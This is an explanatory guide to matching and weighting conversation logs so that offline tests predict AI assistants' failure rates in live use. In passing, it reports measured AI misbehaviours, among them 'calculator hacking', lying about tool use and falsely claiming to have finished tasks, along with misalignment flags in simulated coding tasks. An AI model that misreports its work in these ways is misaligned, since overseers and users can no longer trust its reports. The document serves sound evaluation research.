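A replay can go wrong because people's conversations have changed since the log or because the test environment differs from the live system. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own live conversations. Let F be the original forecast, which used prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes, and P the live rate. Then

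F / P = (F / S) × (S / P)

The ratio F/S compares two sets of prefixes under the same model and test environment, so it measures the error from old prefixes. The ratio S/P compares replayed replies with live ones when both come from GPT-5.4's own traffic, so it measures the error from the test environment. The two errors can cancel. If old prefixes halved the rate and the test environment doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by chance.

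The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for any of the 20 behaviours would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8, in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test replies were generated with different software from the live system's. They have since corrected this mismatch.

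Demographic weights could not have fixed this. A test environment that suppresses a behaviour will usually suppress it for users of every age, and a weighted average cannot be higher than the rate in the cell with the highest rate.

Tools make a realistic environment harder to build. A coding agent may read files, run programs and call websites hundreds of times in one task, and the files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For a test on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees, Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They then showed another model pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing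 would give, once the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

OpenAI has kept using the method on this kind of work. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the system card for that model reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks come from people who work at an AI company, so weighting them to match the ages of Codex's customers would not make them representative of customers' tasks, even if the tools are realistic.

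### Drift over time

People of the same age and sex ask for different things at different times. The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast came from conversations between 11 December and 31 January, and the live rates came from 12 to 26 March. Students probably used ChatGPT differently over the Christmas holidays than in March. Correcting the share of 20-year-olds would change how much their holiday conversations count, but it wouldn't remove this seasonal difference.

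Williams and colleagues also tracked how much each misbehaviour's rate varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical behaviour, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, but for the most variable quarter of behaviours, the change between models was larger. Some of the weekly variation may not come from users, because OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) and made other adjustments during these periods.

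The researchers had sampled from long periods, hoping to cover more kinds of use and smooth out seasonal effects. After seeing the weekly results, they suspected that the most recent conversations would have worked better. This is plausible for a release a few weeks away, but a short window can also fall on an unusual week or, for a health assistant, miss a season entirely. Insights explorer ran from October to February, so its log contains no questions about training in a heatwave, and weighting by age or sex cannot add them.

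Product changes can shift use more abruptly. OpenAI lists new tools, major product changes and world events among the reasons past traffic may not resemble future traffic. If a new version of the health assistant could read scans, people would start sending it scans, and the old log would contain none to replay.

### Conversations that an earlier system shaped

Every prefix after the first message contains replies from the old model, and those replies influenced both what users wrote next and which users continued. Suppose 1,000 women aged 45–54 start conversations with the health assistant, half with simple requests and half with complex ones. The old model handles complex requests badly, so only 200 of the 500 women with complex requests send a second message, compared with 400 of the 500 with simple ones. Complex requests then make up only a third of the second turns in the log.

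If the new model fails on 2% of simple requests and 12% of complex ones, replaying the logged second turns gives a failure rate of 5.3%. But if the new model's better first replies keep 400 women with each kind of request in the conversation, half of the live second turns are complex and the failure rate is 7%. All of these users belong to one cell, so the demographic match is perfect in both cases.

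The interface also affects what users ask. Insights explorer showed users sample questions, and many still told the researchers that they "did not know what to ask", so some of the log probably reflects Google's suggestions more than users' own concerns. Its successor, Ask Coach, also offers up to three follow-up questions after some replies, so users' second messages will differ from those in the Insights explorer log even if the same people send them.

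Deployment Simulation generates only one reply per prefix. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. The limit of about 2.5 on the error from old prefixes is also reassuring, because it covers the combined effect of two differences between GPT-5.2's prefixes and GPT-5.4's: their date and the model that shaped them. But the two models belong to the same series and were released a few months apart. Even a factor of 2.5 is large compared with the change from matching on age in the invented example, which raised the estimate from 3.2% to 3.4%.

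### A test with much older conversations

All of these mismatches are larger in WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to let them publish the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in OpenAI's live traffic.

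The correlation between the predicted and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the live rate. A prediction of 10 in 100,000 could therefore mean a live rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000. Because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to show whether a problem is getting better or worse. In a narrower comparison of three of the models by Williams and colleagues, predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations.

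Old conversations can still reveal a new model's faults. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, long after the last WildChat conversations, but the model did it about as often on WildChat prefixes as in live use.

The predictions were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work (longer tasks in which the model uses tools), including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report that errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This can't describe a typical prediction, because they also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six. They must have handled the data differently for the two figures. Probably a few behaviours almost never occurred in one of the datasets, and dividing by a rate close to zero gives an enormous ratio.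 The agentic predictions were also significantly worse in a statistical test that allows for rare events, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

WildChat conversations are mostly short, which would explain the weakness on agentic behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Even if an evaluator weighted WildChat to the exact age and sex mix of today's ChatGPT users, it would still contain hardly any long tasks with tools.

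### Missing personal context

Many assistants now tailor replies to stored information about the user, but evaluators usually send each test question to a model without any. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) measured the difference this makes. The study recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, divided evenly between Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts many times to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API without any user information.

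Replies to logged-in users varied far more than replies through the API. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API replies but only 35% of replies to real users. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

Personal context may not account for all of this difference, because the consumer products can have their own instructions and settings. Wang and colleagues have better evidence from a simulation that used only the API and added either a stranger's past conversations or an invented user profile to each request. The added context also made the recommendations more varied. On 514 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same model's scores varied between simulated users by an amount comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without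 context. The added conversations came from randomly chosen people and often had nothing to do with the question, so users' own histories might do less harm. Both models are also old now, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

Demographic weights can't make up for missing user histories. Two 50-year-old women with different histories can get different replies to the same question, but a test without histories uses the same generic reply for both. Weighting that reply by the number of 50-year-old women doesn't make it more like what either of them would see.

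Health assistants depend heavily on such context. One sample question for Insights explorer is "Should I start going to bed earlier?", which the assistant can answer properly only with the user's sleep data. To replay the question fairly, an evaluator needs the data as they stood when the user asked.

Insights explorer kept no memory between sessions, and its users disliked replies that were generic or failed to adapt. Google therefore gave Ask Coach a memory for facts such as a user's habit of watching television late at night. If Google replayed the Insights explorer log through Ask Coach, every test would start with an empty memory, which would be realistic for new users but not for people who had used Ask Coach for months.

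### Why ratings are missing

Companies often judge an assistant by the small share of replies that users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or draw their test cases from rated conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) explains that this is risky because people tend to leave a rating when something delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. Whether a reply gets rated therefore depends on the quality that the rating is supposed to measure.

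Let q be the share of replies that are good, r₊ the chance that a user rates a good reply and r₋ the chance that a user rates a bad one. If people rate honestly, then

share of ratings that are positive = q r₊ / (q r₊ + (1 − q) r₋)

Suppose 90% of the health assistant's replies are good in every age group, and users rate 2% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 replies, the company gets 180 positive and 100 negative ratings, so only 64% of the ratings are positive. Because the figure is 64% in every age group, reweighting the groups does not change it.

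The company can't detect the problem from the ratings alone. If only 64% of the assistant's replies were good and users rated 2.8% of all replies regardless of quality, the company would see the same 180 positive and 100 negative ratings. Each group of users has three unknown quantities but only two counts, so the company needs outside information about who leaves ratings.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every reply. They counted the 62.5% of replies with high scores as good, then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad reply as to rate a good one. Of the simulated ratings, 26% were positive, 36 percentage points below the true figure. Weighting by conversation topic, a form of post-stratification, raised the estimate to 36%, still 26 points too low. Topic weights correct for some topics attracting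 more ratings than others, but not for unhappy users rating more often within a topic. Age weights likewise can't correct for unhappy users rating more often within an age group.

The estimate improved to 55% when the researchers added assumptions about how often satisfied users leave ratings and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. Its 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, too wide to support many conclusions. The test also favoured the method, because the assumed rate for satisfied users was centred on 7%, the exact average the researchers had built into the simulation. A company whose users behaved differently from its assumptions could get a much less accurate estimate.

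Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a deployed system that they say had 34% positive feedback but a true quality of 83%. The figures come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication, which is a document that discloses an invention so that nobody else can patent it. The two papers share an author, so the later one is not independent confirmation. Morandi and Viswanathan call the 83% a "recovered" quality, meaning that a correction method produced it rather than a direct measurement. According to them, the core method of Gupta and Morandi is the same topic weighting that missed by 26 points in the simulation. The system's true quality could be well above or below 83%, and finding it would require someone to grade a random sample of all its replies, including those that no user had rated.

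## Adding covariates and reporting the remaining mismatch

Even where weighting can help, evaluators often ignore useful covariates in the log, especially features of the request. For covariates they cannot match on, sensitivity analysis shows how much these would have to matter to change the conclusion.

### Choosing covariates

A company that has graded a pilot sample can estimate how much matching on each candidate covariate would change the plain average, by multiplying the covariate's gap in share by its gap in failure rate. For the invented health assistant, in the version where complex requests are scarce in the log at every age, the results might be:

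| Group | Share of log | Share of live use | Extra failures | Change from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has one brand of phone | 30% | 55% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Writes in Spanish | 5% | 10% | 2 points | 0.1 points |
| Aged 45 or over | 20% | 40% | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| Has a long conversation | 10% | 25% | 4 points | 0.6 points |
| Makes a complex request | 12% | 32% | 10 points | 2.0 points |

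The changes in the last column can't be summed to get their combined effect, because covariates overlap. Long conversations, for instance, may fail more often only because they tend to involve complex requests. It makes sense to start with the covariate that changes the estimate most and add others until the changes become negligible. The company should choose its covariates before the main evaluation, so that it can't pick the ones that give the most flattering result.

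Survey evidence also favours covariates beyond basic demographics. Pew Research Center compared nine opt-in samples on 20 questions with known answers. The most accurate sample used weights that included internet use, voter registration, party and ideology. Its weighting method was also more complex, so the extra variables may not fully explain its accuracy.

To match on a covariate, the evaluator must know its distribution in both the log and live use. *Multiple Auxiliary Variables in Nonresponse Adjustment* notes that most surveys have few variables for both respondents and nonrespondents. AI companies have one advantage, since they can count languages and conversation lengths across all traffic without anyone reading it. But counting topics or complex requests requires software to classify the conversations, which users who refused consent may not have permitted.

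### What extra covariates cost

Adding complexity to age gives the health company four cells:

| Cell | Share of log | Share of live use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, simple | 72% | 48% | 0.67 |
| Under 45, complex | 8% | 12% | 1.5 |
| 45 and over, simple | 16% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 45 and over, complex | 4% | 20% | 5 |

The estimate rises from 3.4% to the correct 5.2%. The effective sample size falls from 8,000 to about 5,700, and the margin of error grows from 0.4 percentage points to 0.7. The largest possible matched subsample shrinks from 5,000 users to 2,000, because older users with complex requests should make up a fifth of the sample and the log has only 400 of them.

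Capping the weight of 5 at 3 would make the estimate depend less on those 400 people and raise the effective sample size to about 7,600, but it would also lower the estimate to 4.6%. In this case, the added bias outweighs the gain in precision.

With more covariates, cells soon become empty. Suppose 20% of logged users are 45 or over, 2% write in Portuguese, 5% ask about medication and 10% have long conversations. If these traits are independent, a log of 10,000 users would contain, on average, 0.2 users with all four. An evaluator can instead rake on the separate shares, or match on combinations of only the two or three covariates that matter most.

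### Checking covariates left out of the matching

Even covariates that the evaluator didn't match on can be compared with the target population. The usual measure is the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (sample mean − target mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is usually the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. For a yes/no trait, each group's mean is the share p with the trait, and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing by the standard deviation puts differences in age, measured in years, and heart rate, measured in beats per minute, on the same scale. An SMD of zero means only that the averages are equal, so a sample with too many people at both extremes of age could still have an SMD of zero for age.

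Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription*, used SMDs to check the sample on which they tested FITTER, an AI system that writes exercise plans for people with cancer or stroke. They drew 100 stroke patients at random from 790 in All of Us, a US research programme that links health records with data from activity trackers. Some of the differences between the 100 and the 790 were:

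| Covariate | SMD |
|---|---|
| Age | −0.06 |
| Weekly steps | −0.10 |
| Share of women | −0.12 |
| Share with poor sleep | −0.24 |
| Sedentary hours per week | 0.27 |
| Resting heart rate | 0.39 |

The researchers call differences below 0.10 very small and those below 0.20 small. But in a random sample of n people from a group of N, chance alone gives the SMD a standard deviation of about √((1 − n/N) / n), which is 0.09 for the sample of 100 here. More than a quarter of covariates would therefore differ by more than 0.10 in either direction, and about one in 20 would differ by more than 0.18.

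For a single covariate, a difference as large as the one for sedentary hours would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But the comparison covers 64 recorded traits and categories, and if these were independent, about a fifth of random samples would show at least one difference that large. Heart rate was available for fewer than half of the 790 patients. If the same was true of the sample, the SMD for heart rate has a standard deviation of at least 0.13, so its value of 0.39 is no more surprising than the 0.27 for sedentary hours. Both differences may also come from the same chance imbalance, since inactive people tend to have higher resting heart rates.

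The researchers drew the patients at random, so none of this is evidence of selection, but it can still affect the result. If an extra standard deviation of sedentary time raised the failure rate by three percentage points, an SMD of 0.27 would raise the measured rate by 0.8 points. That is small compared with the sampling error. An AI judge found safety violations in 3 of the 100 stroke patients' plans, which gives a 95% interval from 0.6% to 8.5%.

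A large SMD is much stronger evidence of selection when it comes from a large log. In the health company's age-matched subsample of 5,000, 14% of requests are complex, compared with 32% in live use. The SMD is −0.44, about 30 times what chance would typically produce.

### Weights from a classifier

A classifier can produce weights for many covariates at once, without cells. The evaluator combines logged cases with a sample from the target population and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If e is the estimated probability that a case came from the log, and the two groups are the same size, the weight of a logged case is

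w = (1 − e) / e

Older users with complex requests make up 4% of the log and 20% of live use. For a case in this cell, a well-trained classifier would give e = 4 / (4 + 20) = 0.167 and a weight of 5, the same as post-stratification. The classifier's advantage is that it can use covariates such as exact age or message length without binning them. But it needs each person's covariates from the target population, whereas post-stratification needs only totals. The evaluator should also calculate each case's weight with a classifier trained on other cases, since a flexible classifier can memorise its training data.

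*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests weights of this kind on US census data, using samples whose ages differ from the target's. Across 818 features, weighting reduced the largest SMD from 0.56 to 0.16 in one sample and from 0.54 to 0.19 in another. The paper treats the remaining imbalance as a limitation, but much of it could be chance. In a random sample of 333, the reported effective sample size, the largest of 818 independent SMDs would typically be about 0.18.

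Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, give rules of thumb, which they call "operational defaults", for when such weights are usable. They compare panels of consumers simulated by language models with a firm's real customers. They consider the overlap adequate if the effective sample size is more than 10% of the panel, advise caution between 1% and 10%, and advise against using the panel below 1%.

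The rules suit simulated consumers, which cost little to generate, better than graded conversations. If clinicians have graded 1,000 replies, 10% is an effective sample size of only 100. An evaluator should look at the effective sample size itself and the resulting margin of error.

Effective sample size can be misleading when the groups barely overlap, so Tigre and Souto also check how well the classifier separates them. If the classifier is almost certain that every logged case came from the log, all the weights are tiny but nearly equal, and the formula gives a large effective sample size. Tigre and Souto reject a panel if the classifier correctly ranks more than 95% of random pairs made up of one case from each group. A similar check in *SymptomAI* gave 59.1%.

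Weights can pass these checks even when they omit a covariate that matters. If the health company weighted by age alone, its classifier would rank 60% of pairs correctly, and the effective sample size would be 80% of the log. With age and complexity, the figures would be 64% and 57%. Both sets of weights pass easily, and the age-only weights look better, but the age-only estimate is 1.8 points too low.

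### Correcting cheap grades with a few expert ones

Extra covariates create more cells to grade, which makes cheap automated grades attractive. But automated graders make mistakes, and may make more of them in some cells than in others. **Prediction-powered inference** uses a small number of expert grades to correct them. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the correction separately in each cell:

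cell estimate = λ × (average automated grade, all cases) + average of (expert grade − λ × automated grade), expert-graded cases

λ sets how much the estimate relies on the automated grader, and the method calculates it from the data. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the experts' grades. Suppose λ is 1 and the automated grader fails 2.5% of replies to all 2,000 older users in the log. Clinicians grade 400 of those replies and fail 4.5%, while the automated grader fails 3% of the same 400. The estimate is 2.5% + (4.5% − 3%) = 4%. It is below the clinicians' 4.5% because the automated grader failed 3% of the 400 replies but only 2.5% of the full set, which suggests that the 400 were slightly worse than average.

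The evaluator then adds up the cell estimates, weighted by the target shares. This works even if the automated grader is biased, as long as the experts' cases are a random sample of each cell and the cell shares are right. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, stratifying never makes the estimate of an average less precise if each cell's share of the sample matches its share of the population.

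glide's *Stratified data*, a guide to a Python package for these methods, gives a simulated example with 4,400 conversations from three regions. Human annotators grade 400 of them:

| Grades used | Estimated rate of false statements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 3.9% | 3.3–4.5% |
| Human only | 7.0% | 4.5–9.5% |
| Both, corrected by region | 7.0% | 5.0–9.0% |

The true rate is 8.4%. The automated grades alone give a narrow interval around the wrong value. Combining them with the human grades raises the effective sample size from 400 to 603, which is equivalent to adding about 200 human grades.

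Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, give a formula that predicts gains of this kind:

gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

where π is the fraction of cases with expert grades and R² is the share of the variance in expert grades that the cheap signals explain. In glide's example, the automated and human grades have a correlation of about 0.6, so R² is about 0.36 and the formula gives a gain of 1.5, or about 600 effective cases. An automated grader with a correlation of 0.2 would add only about 4%.

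Zhang and colleagues' method, LACE, can combine several cheap signals, such as automated grades, a model's stated confidence and disagreement between graders. It can also weight a test set to resemble live use. The evaluator needs the mix of topics or other features in live use, cheap signals for every case and expert grades for a random subset. With one signal, the estimate is

weighted expert average − β × (weighted signal average in the graded subset − weighted signal average in the full set)

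where β is estimated from the data. If clinicians fail 5.6% after weighting, the automated grader fails 4% of the clinicians' cases and 3.5% of the full set, and β is 0.8, the estimate is 5.6% − 0.8 × 0.5% = 5.2%.

The weighting depends on the same assumption as matching. Zhang and colleagues tested LACE's estimates for separate topics and difficulty levels on eight benchmarks, and found that LACE was 2.7 to 11 times as efficient as using expert grades alone. They provide theory but no experiments for the version weighted to live use, so it may not be as efficient on a deployment log.

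Evaluators can also introduce errors by reusing a correction from a different set of cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of flagged replies that are truly bad depends on how common bad replies are. Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If half the replies in a calibration set are bad, 98% of the grader's flags are correct. If 5% of replies in live use are bad, only 68% of its flags are correct. The 80% and 2% rates carry over better, if the grader behaves the same way on both sets.

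*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) covers cases where the human raters, or the replies they rated, differ from the people or replies in live use. Its method predicts the rating of every case in the target population, partly from a language model told to rate as a person with particular traits would. It then adds the average prediction error on the cases that people rated, weighted to resemble the target population. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are good. *OTROPE* (2026) uses a related approach that calculates weights from the text of the replies, so that human ratings of one model's replies can help evaluate another's.

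This protection has limits. Guerdan and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded traits would give the same reply the same rating on average, whether or not they are in the sample. In Tigre and Souto's simulations of a similar method, 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time in some cases where one of the two models was wrong. When people's willingness to answer depended on what their answer would be, the intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. For the same reason, these methods can't correct ratings that come mainly from annoyed users.

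### How strong an omitted covariate would have to be

*Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (Hartman and Huang, 2022) has one method for covariates that appear in the sample but not in the population data, and another for covariates that appear in neither.

A covariate that appears in the sample is easier to handle, because the evaluator can try different values for its share of the population. Suppose the health company will release its new model only if replies fail less than 5% of the time. It has labelled complex requests in its log but doesn't know how common they are in live use. Simple requests fail 2% of the time and complex ones 12%, so

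failure rate = 2% + 10% × share of complex requests

The age-matched sample has 14% complex requests, which gives an estimate of 3.4%. The estimate reaches 5% if complex requests make up 30% of live use. The company can look for evidence of the actual share of complex requests, for example by asking a random sample of users what they last used the assistant for.

Hartman and Huang tried this on a 2020 election poll in Michigan. After weighting, 67% of respondents were following the election very closely, but the share among all voters was unknown. Varying the assumed share from 0% to 100% hardly changed Joe Biden's estimated lead, so the pollsters could safely leave political interest out of the weights.

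For a covariate that nobody has recorded, they derive this formula:

bias = ρ × √(var(Y) × var(w) × R² / (1 − R²))

Here var(Y) is the variance of the outcome in the sample, and var(w) is the variance of the actual weights after they are scaled to average 1. The ideal weights are those the evaluator would use if the omitted covariate were available. R² is the share of the ideal weights' variance that comes from the error in the actual weights, and ρ is the correlation between that error and the outcome. The evaluator knows the two variances but has to consider plausible values for R² and ρ.

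If the health company had never labelled complex requests, it would have only its age weights of 0.75 and 2, which have a variance of 0.25. The failure rate in the log is 3.2%, so var(Y) is 0.031. For the true rate to reach 5%, the bias must be −1.6 points. These combinations would produce it:

| Size of correlation ρ | R² needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93% |
| 0.10 | 77% |
| 0.20 | 45% |
| 0.40 | 17% |

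Hartman and Huang summarise the boundary with a "robustness value", the point where R² equals ρ². To reverse the conclusion, the error would have to explain this share of the variance in both the ideal weights and the outcome. The value is 0.17 for the health company. It was 0.11 for the Michigan poll, where Biden led by 4.6 points, but only 0.01 for the North Carolina poll, where Donald Trump led by 0.4 points. Both polls had the right winner, so a conclusion with a low robustness value is fragile but may still be correct.

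The health company's robustness value of 0.17 makes its estimate look safer than it is. Complex requests produce an R² of 67% and a ρ of −0.14, which gives a bias of −1.8 points. The error in the weights explains only 2% of the variance in failures, but it is large enough that the true rate exceeds 5%. This is a particular danger when failures are rare, because most requests of any kind succeed and no covariate predicts failures very well. Evaluators should therefore report the whole boundary and not just the robustness value, as Hartman and Huang recommend.

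To judge which values are plausible, Hartman and Huang leave out each known covariate in turn and measure the effect. In Michigan, an omitted covariate would change the predicted winner only if it caused more than twice as much bias as omitting party identification, one of the strongest predictors of how Americans vote. In North Carolina, 31% as much bias would be enough.

Age is a weak benchmark for the health company. Leaving it out changes the estimate by 0.2 points, so an omitted covariate would need to cause eight times as much bias to hide a failure rate of 5%. Leaving out request complexity causes nine times as much. Hartman and Huang warn that a large ratio may only mean that the known covariates are weak, and they decline to set any thresholds.

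Their main formula doesn't work for a matched subsample, because every case has the same weight, so var(w) is zero. The evaluator then has to guess the variance of the ideal weights, and the bias is ρ × √(var(Y) × variance of the ideal weights). The evaluator can instead analyse the weighted log that the subsample was drawn from. The R package senseweight calculates robustness values and the comparisons with known covariates.

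### When an auditor sees only a sample

Outside auditors have a further problem if the company chooses which cases they see. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, show that a company can select a sample that passes tests of distributional similarity but makes an unfair system look fair. Passing such a test shows only that the test found no difference in the features it compared.

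Detecting this requires access to the full dataset, from which a regulator can calculate the failure rate or fairness measure directly. If grading everything would cost too much, the regulator can draw many random samples of the same size and check whether the submitted one is unusually far from the full data. For a matched subsample, the regulator should draw the comparison samples using the company's stated matching procedure, since an honestly drawn matched sample will differ from a simple random one. Better still, the regulator can draw the sample itself, so that the company cannot choose it.

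The auditor also needs to know how many users and conversations the company excluded, and why, to judge how the log differs from live use.

### The privacy cost

Every covariate the company adds makes individuals easier to identify. A cell defined by age, language, medical topic and conversation length may contain only one person. Weights can also reveal information. In the four-cell example, anyone with a weight of 5 is at least 45 and made a complex request.

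Protecting privacy can limit an evaluation, as it did for FITTER. All of Us does not let researchers export participants' data, so Li and colleagues could not test commercial models through their usual interfaces and instead used an open model small enough to run on the programme's own platform. Their published tables also report the sizes of small groups only as "<20", so readers cannot check those groups precisely.

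Asking for more personal details might also discourage users from consenting to testing, which could introduce more bias than the new covariate removes. It therefore makes sense to start with request features the company already has, such as language and length, and to store complexity as a yes/no label rather than keeping extra text. Ethnicity, diagnoses and other sensitive traits are worth collecting if a pilot study shows that they predict failures, or if the company needs to check whether the system works worse for a particular group. The company can collect them from a small, separate group of volunteers instead of adding them to every log entry.

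### What to disclose

A report on a matched evaluation should state:

- the target population, the dates it covers, the source of its shares, and whether the result counts users, conversations or turns
- which people and conversations the log excludes, and what fraction of live use it covers
- the covariates and bins, where the labels came from, and any cells the evaluator merged or dropped
- how the evaluator drew the cases, how many were graded, the largest weight and the effective sample size
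- the failure rate before and after matching, with margins of error and results for important subgroups
- SMDs for covariates left out of the matching, with the amount of missing data
- who or what graded the replies, and how often automated and expert grades disagreed in each cell
- how strong an omitted covariate would have to be to change the conclusion
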